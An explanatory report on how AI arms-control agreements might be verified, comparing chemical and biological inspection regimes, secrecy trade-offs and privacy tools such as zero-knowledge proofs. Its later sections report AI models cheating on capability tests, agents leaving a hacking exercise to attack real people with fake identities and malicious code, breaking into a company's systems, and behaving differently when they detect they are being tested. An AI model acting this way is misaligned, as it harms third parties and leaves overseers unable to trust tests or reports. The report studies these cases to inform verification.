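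The system also depends on its members' payments. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said members had not paid about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, and that she had asked every division to pause operational work from December 1. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* singles out the United States for late payment. If an AI inspectorate were funded the same way, its richest members could weaken inspections by not paying on time, without formally breaking any inspection rule.

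### The inspection that no state has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members) within 12 hours.

On paper, this is the strongest inspection right in any treaty discussed here. No member has used it since the convention came into force in 1997, although the OPCW rehearses for it.

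In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari attribute the lack of formal challenges to politics. They write that states do not issue them when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. The accuser also takes risks. It may have to expose its intelligence sources, it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and it may be challenged in return. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some violations, but the lack of challenges cannot confirm that.

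Their remedy for AI is to have any anomaly in the monitoring of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This is promising, but it would work only if false alarms were rare. If monitors watched 500 data centers, each with a 2 percent chance of an innocent anomaly per year, inspectors would have to investigate about ten false alarms annually. At 20 percent there would be about a hundred, and the parties would soon start asking for exemptions. Governments would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly, and each would want a definition that excluded its own secret programs.

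The timetable for challenge inspections would also need to change. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it can take up to 108 hours from the landing to let the team through the perimeter. Traces of a nerve agent can stay in soil or pipework for much longer than that, but a data center's operator can delete files in seconds.

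### Chlorine

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared, but government forces continued to use chemical weapons.

Part of the explanation is a familiar problem: Syria's declaration was incomplete. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and a substantial number of munitions. The OPCW raised 26 issues with the declaration and had resolved only seven by March 2026. President Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors much better access. Besides the 26 sites Syria declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify,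 Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions. Syria destroyed 42 munitions that August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Even a complete declaration would not have dealt with chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it, and manufacturers use it to make PVC. Syria could lawfully own as much as its industry needed without declaring it. Helicopters then dropped chlorine cylinders on towns. OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma two months later, where 43 people died.

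An inspector at a Syrian waterworks could have counted every chlorine cylinder and found nothing wrong. Under the general purpose criterion, chlorine became a weapon once someone intended to use it in an attack, but the clearest evidence of that intention was the attack itself. Investigating after an attack is slow. The OPCW published its findings in January 2026 on a pressurized cylinder that a government helicopter had dropped on Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

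Location can sometimes provide a clue before an attack. Former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, where there was less reason to expect them than at a waterworks. The organization thought the cylinders might count as chemical weapons and asked the new Syrian authorities to keep them in place. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on December 24 and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, and the officials promised an investigation. The inspectors found some parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

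### Novichok and the lag in the list

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. According to CBW Events, a project that chronicles the convention's meetings, it was not on the convention's schedules. Using it was still illegal, because the general purpose criterion covers any chemical used to poison people. But the routine system for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to a laboratory that made it.

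The members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 effective June 7, 2020, 27 months after the attack and more than 25 years after a Russian chemist publicly revealed the program. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones, but that compound was again not on the list.

Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the cause was epibatidine. This frog toxin is not on the schedules, and chemists can also synthesize it. Russia denies responsibility for the poisonings. The director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

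A broad definition like this can cover a poison that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors need a list to know where to go. An AI treaty could use both. For example, it might forbid any AI system intended to disable the other side's nuclear command network, and list the chips and training run sizes that inspectors would check. But its list would become outdated faster than the convention's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the convention's 1997 procedures largely still hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An amendment that took as long as the Novichok one would arrive one to four cycles late.

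### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But quantity is poor evidence in biology, because living agents reproduce. With enough nutrients, a bacterium that divides every half hour can divide 20 times in ten hours, multiplying about a millionfold. A state could therefore keep one vial, which might be lawful, and grow a large stock only when it wanted one. It could also destroy the stock before an inspection and regrow it later. Safeguards on plutonium can rely on weighing it because stored plutonium does not multiply. Model weights are closer to the vial of bacteria than to plutonium, because they are just as easy to multiply.

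The equipment also has both lawful and weapons uses. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

Import quantities did help to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. Iraq described its Al Hakam plant as a producer of animal feed. United Nations inspectors found that the country had imported about 40 tonnes of the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed well under a tonne a year, and that Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. The inspectors had applied the test of types and quantities by identifying a supply that did not fit the stated purpose. But as with Iraq's nuclear program, they needed powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war.

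In 1991 the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. Over four sessions in 1992 and 1993, the experts assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, surveys of scientific publications, interviews, audits, sampling and permanent on-site monitoring. They considered how well each measure could distinguish prohibited from permitted work and how it would affect commercial secrets. In their September 1993 report, they concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention, alone or in combination, though to varying degrees.

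Negotiations on a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman had a 210-page draft that provided for regular visits to declared facilities, investigations of suspicious ones and an organization to carry them out. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected both the draft and the whole approach that July. It argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business. War on the Rocks lists commercial confidentiality, biodefense work and export controls among the disputes.

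The American objection is strong if visits are meant to certify that a plant is not being used to make weapons, because a clean fermenter proves very little. It is a weaker objection to compulsory declarations, which would have let investigators compare a government's claims with import records, as inspectors did in Iraq.

Progress since then has been slow. In December 2022 the members created a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, according to the American government's announcement in EIN Presswire, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby wrote in CBW Magazine (2025) that the convention was unlikely to get stronger soon, and that any future attempt to strengthen it would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly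 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system would need data, and the convention has no verified declarations to supply it.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain more generally why some technologies are harder to control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how closely monitors have to look. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in the rest of the military, and it determines how much else monitors will learn while looking.

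Satellites can monitor missile silos without exposing much else, because silos are easy to distinguish from civilian facilities and barely integrated with other activities. Biotechnology is the worst case for monitoring because its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and it is deeply integrated with other activities. Monitors have to inspect it up close, which exposes the most unrelated information.

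Chemistry is just as integrated as biology, but inspection is easier because a sample can show whether a listed chemical is present. Industry's attitude also mattered. US chemical manufacturers helped shape the convention and supported it, while the US pharmaceutical industry resisted intrusive visits under the biological protocol.

AI occupies more than one position on these two variables. The placements in the table below are rough, and the disputed ones are discussed after it.

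| Item | Distinguishability | Integration | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Inspectors can tell them from ordinary chips, but not a permitted use from a prohibited one by looking | High, though large numbers sit in relatively few data centers | A Schedule 3 chemical |
| Large training runs | Size is measurable with access, purpose is not | High in purpose, but few developers can afford them | A plant using a Schedule 2 chemical |
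| Model weights | A dangerous model's file looks like a harmless one's | High once many companies use the model | A vial of bacteria |
| AI behavior | Visible only in use or in tests | Very high, because many sectors use the same models | Tear gas |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider AI structurally harder to verify than chemistry because sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips trains both medical models and cyberweapons. They are right about sarin, but it is the easiest case for chemical inspectors. Phosgene would be a fairer comparison, since it killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make mattress foam. The chemical system has handled phosgene by tracking tonnages and inspecting a sample of the plants, without having to prove what every tonne was for.

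The dispute over chips is partly about what the treaty would be trying to control. Critics including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. That places AI at the difficult end of both variables. In his report on nuclear verification, Baker studied the narrower problem of AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if there were affordable ways to check hardware while protecting secrets, and if governments started building a verification system before they needed a complete one.

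The two positions are largely compatible, because warehouses full of specialized chips can be counted even though it may be impossible to restrict AI as a whole. The wording of a rule also affects how many distinctions inspectors have to make. The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional, so nobody had to establish what was in the warhead. Similarly, compliance with a cap on the total number of advanced chips would not depend on how the chips were used.

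But a cap like that would restrict hospitals and software companies along with armies. A low cap on chips could cost the civilian economy a great deal, whereas banning conventional missiles together with nuclear ones cost it nothing. Deep integration would still be an obstacle, though more because of the economic cost than because of problems for inspectors. Baker's case is therefore strongest for high caps, or for rules that only require owners to declare their chips.

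The number of sites also supports Baker's argument. The OPCW conducts about 200 inspections a year to cover more than 5,000 plants. If an AI agreement covered 150 large data centers, 200 inspections would average more than one per data center each year. This advantage would disappear if developers could do the prohibited work on small clusters in ordinary offices.

Limits on model weights and AI behavior are harder to verify than limits on chips. A cap on chips can apply regardless of their purpose, but a promise that an AI system will not recommend a nuclear launch concerns only what the system does. Tear gas raises a similar difficulty, although CS, a common type, can leave a residue that a laboratory can find weeks later. An AI system's advice may leave no record unless its operator chose to keep one.

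## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons partly because it worried about what inspectors might learn about its biodefense work and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such worries have prevented a large share of the arms control agreements that rivals might otherwise have made.

### Enough access, but not too much

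Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states don't agree to arm less. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and two rivals that arm at the same pace often end up roughly where they began, so an agreement would leave both better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in. With enough access, the rival would catch any cheating at once and could respond as if there had never been an agreement.

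States refuse that much access because inspectors who come to look for banned weapons at a base may also learn how to attack it. Any agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Let L be the lowest chance of detection that makes cheating not worth trying. Let H be the highest chance of detection that a state can allow before the other side learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. If u is the chance of detection from satellites and spies alone, then:

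- if u ≥ L, the rivals can agree without inspections;
- if u < L, they can agree only if L ≤ H, with inspections that bring the chance of detection somewhere between L and H.

Suppose satellites give each side a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation within a year, and each needs a 60 percent chance to accept an agreement. If inspections could raise the chance to 75 percent before they revealed too much, an agreement would be possible. If the banned weapons would be stored next to an air defense headquarters, inspections might raise it to only 50 percent before they revealed too much, and there would be no agreement even though both sides wanted one.

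How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much a cheater would gain and how fast. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden bomb matters more when the other side has none. The amount of monitoring a state can accept depends mostly on what other secrets are near the limited item.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing except compliance. However tempting it is to cheat, the parties can keep expanding monitors' access until detection is nearly certain. This is a strong theoretical argument for the privacy technology that AI researchers are working on. But the model assumes that both sides gain from avoiding an arms race and that monitors never mistake an honest state for a cheater.

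### Iraq, the interwar navies and the INF Treaty

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the risk to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Their conclusion may be too confident, since they also report that Iraq planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

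Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed its weakness. Its stocks of war materials had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard." If the French had seen the shortage, they would have doubted Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

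In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth and radar technology to Soviet inspectors. After talks resumed in 1985, the United States eventually proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also changed its mind, deciding that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How much inspection a state will accept is therefore partly a matter of judgment and can rise without new equipment.

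The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. There is good evidence in all three that officials worried about espionage. It is harder to show that the worry was decisive, because a government that does not want an agreement can always give secrecy as its reason.

### Covers, managed access and information barriers

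In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for a host's ability to limit what the other side collects and confirm that the limit works. A host can decide where an inspector walks but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to accept because the two sides can agree on its direction and resolution. The host has to understand an instrument to confirm its limits, so a well-known or even outdated one can be better than the latest model.

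New START's covers over reentry vehicles are the simplest device of this kind. Managed access applies the same idea to a whole site. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms to enter. If they choose 10 of 40 rooms at random and four contain prohibited work, they have about a 70 percent chance of entering at least one of those four. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation in anything it keeps closed.

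An information barrier is an instrument that measures something secret but displays only an agreed answer. OPCW inspectors already carry one to chemical plants. Their portable analyzer has a mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so a company's other ingredients stay private. Warheads are harder to check this way because the radiation that identifies a warhead also carries information about its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only whether it was weapons-grade and above an agreed mass. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

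In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Suppose neutrons passing through a real warhead would add 300, 700 and 450 counts to three detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with 700, 300 and 550 counts. Afterward each detector reads 1,000, which reveals nothing about the warhead. A fake that added 300, 500 and 450 counts would give 1,000, 800 and 1,000, and the inspectors would notice.

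The host could load a set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors decide which to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead both sides accept as real. A host that rigged one set would have a 50 percent chance of being caught each round, and a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds. A Princeton team tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. The inspectors still need one warhead they know is real, which they might get by taking it from a deployed missile picked at random.

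The host fears that any of these instruments might reveal secrets, while the inspector fears that it might report false results. The two sides can build several identical copies and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. However, the inspector can never take home the copy that measured a real warhead, because it might have stored the measurement. Moritz Kütt and Glaser reduced the problem by building a detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 3,500 transistors that was designed long before anyone thought of using it to inspect warheads.

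No treaty has yet used an information barrier on a nuclear warhead. The treaties that worked relied on covers and simple neutron counters.

### What a check on a training run gives away

A cluster of AI chips may hold several kinds of secrets. Some information that would help verify a cap on training compute would also be valuable to a rival.

| What a monitor might examine | What it shows about the cap | What else a rival could learn |
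|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and cluster layout | The most computation the site could do | How quickly the country could concentrate its computing power, and where the weak points are |
| Utilization and power use | How much computation took place | Breakdowns, bottlenecks and the timing of experiments |
| Training code | Whether the declared total is plausible | Methods that the rival lacks |
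| Training data | Whether the declared run is real | Commercial, personal or intelligence material |
| Other work on the same chips | Whether part of the run is hidden there | Military and intelligence projects |

Declaring even a single number can reveal something important. Suppose an American company declares that it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Chinese company needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train one that performs equally well. The Chinese company would learn that its methods are about a third as efficient. If the monitors had reported only that the American run was below 10²⁶ FLOP, the Chinese company would have learned much less.

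A yes-or-no answer protects the total only if the other side cannot keep asking. If a verifier could choose a new threshold each time, seven answers would locate any total below 1.28 × 10²⁶ to within 10²⁴. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, as well as the form of the answers.

### Returning only the answer

Some processors support confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. To check secret data this way, two parties first agree on a checking program and inspect its code. Attestation then confirms that the machine is running that program. The secret data go in encrypted, and only the agreed result comes out.

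Both the developer and the verifier may have secrets to protect. The verifier's questions about biological weapons, for example, may contain some of the knowledge they test for, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined in which each side kept data secret from the other.

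Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that its designers did not build it to resist attacks by the United States or China. The TEE.fail attack supports this warning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes confidential computing as better suited to checks on a single chip than to whole frontier training runs, because the implementations it reviewed did not work across several chips. Newer chips may have relaxed that limit, but a large run would need the protection to hold across thousands of chips.

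A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a developer prove to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer first makes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of its data and model that it cannot change later. It then does extra computation to prove that the committed files satisfy a rule, for example that training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The verifier checks the proof mathematically without seeing the files, so nobody has to rely on the developer's hardware to protect secrets or report accurately.

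Making the proof is the slow part. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step of a small image model with 10 million weights took about 15 minutes, while checking the proof took a fraction of a second. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ weights is 40,000 times larger and trains for many steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends such proofs for audits of AI companies only "when technically feasible."

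These proofs also have limits in principle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) finds that efficient proofs are impossible for some computations that depend on answers from an outside source, but become possible if the source signs its answers. This could matter for models that query databases or other programs during training.

Like recomputation, a proof covers only the work the developer declares. To help account for the rest, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device with network taps on all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The design is still schematic.

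**Secure inspection facilities.** The third option is to bring the secrets to a building that both sides guard. In Harack's version, the developer's machines produce commitments while they work. Later the developer takes the original data to a neutral data center, where computers check that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release the result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers that it trusts. Both sets would repeat the declared work, and the parties would compare the results under controlled conditions, because the results would differ if one side had rigged its machines.

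Limiting how much data can leave the facility protects large files very well. If the facility could release only one kilobyte a day, smuggling out an 800-gigabyte model in those messages would take 800 million days. The limit protects ideas less well, because a description of a better training method might fit in a kilobyte. Staff could also carry secrets out. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third-party monitor can in principle remove the trade-off, but only if neither side can penetrate it. The monitor in Iraq was reportedly penetrated.

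*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small clusters that two rivals can jointly secure, and server enclosures that reveal tampering, among the technologies still to be developed. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these systems can withstand a major intelligence service determined to steal from it or fool it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other, and acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

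### Better analysis helps both sides of the trade-off

In an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on arms control and AI, Mark Daley argues that verification should be "filterable," meaning that the answer about compliance should be technically and institutionally separable from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The verification body would have to state which adversaries it was designed to withstand, limit how long it kept data, and test how much someone could learn by repeating queries or combining the answers with other sources. Daley cites a study that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that monitoring of frontier training could meet this standard against a state.

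Daley asks for so much because AI also improves the analysis of whatever the monitors collect. Software that finds a hidden training run in power records may also find out when a laboratory runs its experiments. A series of harmless reports, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, might show when a company will finish its next model. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them years later with better software. Daley fears a cycle in which the inspected state shares less data because it worries about such inferences, and the other side demands more access because it is less certain.

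In the notation above, whether better analysis raises or lowers H depends on whether it improves detection or spying more. Daley shows that both effects exist but does not measure which is larger. In 2021, Vaynman expected AI to make monitoring faster but, on balance, to make agreements less likely. She thought a host would have little control over what an opponent's secret algorithms extracted from the data. Her conclusion applies best to open-ended analysis. A small checking program avoids much of the problem if both sides have read it and the data never leave the building.

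### What states have accepted before

Baker responds to worries about secrecy by pointing to what states have already accepted. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also let foreign inspectors and equipment get physically close to sensitive things. He concludes that secrecy need not be a greater obstacle for AI if there are secure ways to inspect chips.

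The comparison is convincing for locations, because a large data center is hard to hide and its address is often public. The comparison is less convincing for what the chips contain. An inspector at a silo could learn something about a missile but could not leave with a working copy of it, whereas someone who gets a model's weights has the model. The missile bases were also less secret than they seem, because satellites had already photographed many of them. The comparison therefore depends mostly on Baker's condition about secure inspection methods.

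Military computing may need a separate solution. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this arrangement, arguing that access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a later attack, so a stricter agreement might have been impossible. An AI agreement could similarly let each side exempt a few military clusters from checks on what they compute, while inspectors still counted the chips going into them. If the exempt clusters held 5,000 chips in total, a training run that took 30,000 chips 93 days would take them about a year and a half.

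China has already objected to one form of chip monitoring, and it could see a location check as a first step toward a remote off switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

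*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export controls could be a way to test methods that international agreements might use later. That makes sense technically, but it could backfire politically, because China would first encounter these methods when a rival used them against it without its consent. A treaty could apply the same checks to American chips and let Chinese engineers take samples apart. But Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, far more for them to examine than the 3,500 in Kütt and Glaser's processor.

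## Why AI behavior is hard to count

Suppose rivals solved the secrecy problem and let inspectors count every chip, hash every file of model weights and repeat any part of a training run. The inspectors could then check most promises about inputs, but they would still struggle to check promises about what AI systems do, because it is unclear what they would count.

Michaela Dodge, a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, think this problem rules out AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they write that Washington and Beijing both make a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons suited to "count-and-cap verification logic." They point out that the same model can produce a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign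 and help design a protein in a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory."

Missiles were suited to counting because the two sides could agree on what one missile was and inspectors could learn something about the rest from a random sample. A missile also stayed the same between visits unless a crew worked on it, and each side decided how many to keep. AI behavior differs from missiles on each of these points, to varying degrees.

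### What counts as one

Two honest testers can get very different results from the same AI model, as happened when METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using strategies that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts.

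| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest of METR's three figures is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Nuclear counting rules could also change a total greatly, but both sides knew roughly what the forces consisted of and were mainly choosing how to add them up. METR's figures leave real doubt about what the model can do, and all three depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

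A model's score also depends on the test's harness, the program that passes the model each task and controls what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

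Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced the 99.9 percent, the standard harness gave 54.8 percent, and at a lower setting it gave 17.5 percent. If a treaty required special controls on any model that scored above 80 percent, Astra could fall above or below that threshold. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with features its own developer designed.

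For new missiles, START I generally counted the largest number of reentry vehicles flown. An AI agreement could similarly assign each model the highest score anyone had obtained from it, with any harness. This is probably the best rule available, but the score could rise after the parties had classified the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how two changes to the harness raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in use. Under this rule, a similar discovery could suddenly put a party over a limit without the party building or moving anything.

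These are measurements of ability. A limit on conduct would need a unit for counting acts, which is even harder to define. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps on their own to complete a task. In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet.

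AISI catalogued 19 such actions but cautions that they "were not separate incidents." Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. So the total could be 19 actions, 10 runs or a few connected behaviors. A treaty that allowed 15 violations a year would need to specify which of these it counts.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. Looking up a stranger, opening an account and posting a comment are ordinary acts that became an attack only in combination. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from incidents with its own long-running models, and now has monitors consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. This is a sensible way to judge conduct,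 but it makes violations hard to count because two reviewers may disagree about where a sequence begins and what it was for.

### What clean tests can show

Inspectors at a missile base sample from a fixed list, so in principle they could remove all doubt by checking every item. There is no list of the things an AI model will do next year, so testers can only estimate how often it misbehaves.

Suppose a model has the same chance p of breaking a rule in each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably consistent with n clean tests, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

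(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Testers who see no violations in n tests can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03 percent. A popular model might carry out a million tasks a day, so a rate of 0.03 percent would mean 300 violations a day. To lower the bound to one violation a day, testers would need 3 million clean tests. To lower it to one a year, they would need about 1.1 billion.

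The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But for the gravest promises, such as never recommending a nuclear launch, even rare violations matter. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played military or foreign policy decision-makers in simulated conflicts. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions. Behavior that occurs once in a hundred tries has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in a hundred tests.

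After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. In the published results, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in commercial use, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent. This is a large improvement whatever the number of tests, but the strength of the promise it could support depends on that number. If there were 500 tests, the upper bound on Astra's violation rate would be 0.6 percent, or 6,000 violations in a million tasks of that kind.

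Tests are often not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the 10,000 tests consisted of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model's behavior depended almost entirely on the scenario. The testers would have learned about only 100 situations, and the bound would be closer to 3 percent than to 0.03 percent. AISI found a more direct form of dependence. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

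### Tests that a model recognizes

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. An SS-25 gave off the same neutrons whether or not an inspector was present. AI models, however, increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness can change how they behave.

Early evidence suggested that awareness of being tested made models behave better. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In tests, one model's rate of covert actions, that of o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the researchers also found that reasoning about being tested itself reduced a model's covert actions, as Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts, so some of the improvement might not have carried over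 to ordinary use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) confirms that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a task. The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's news report on the research, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

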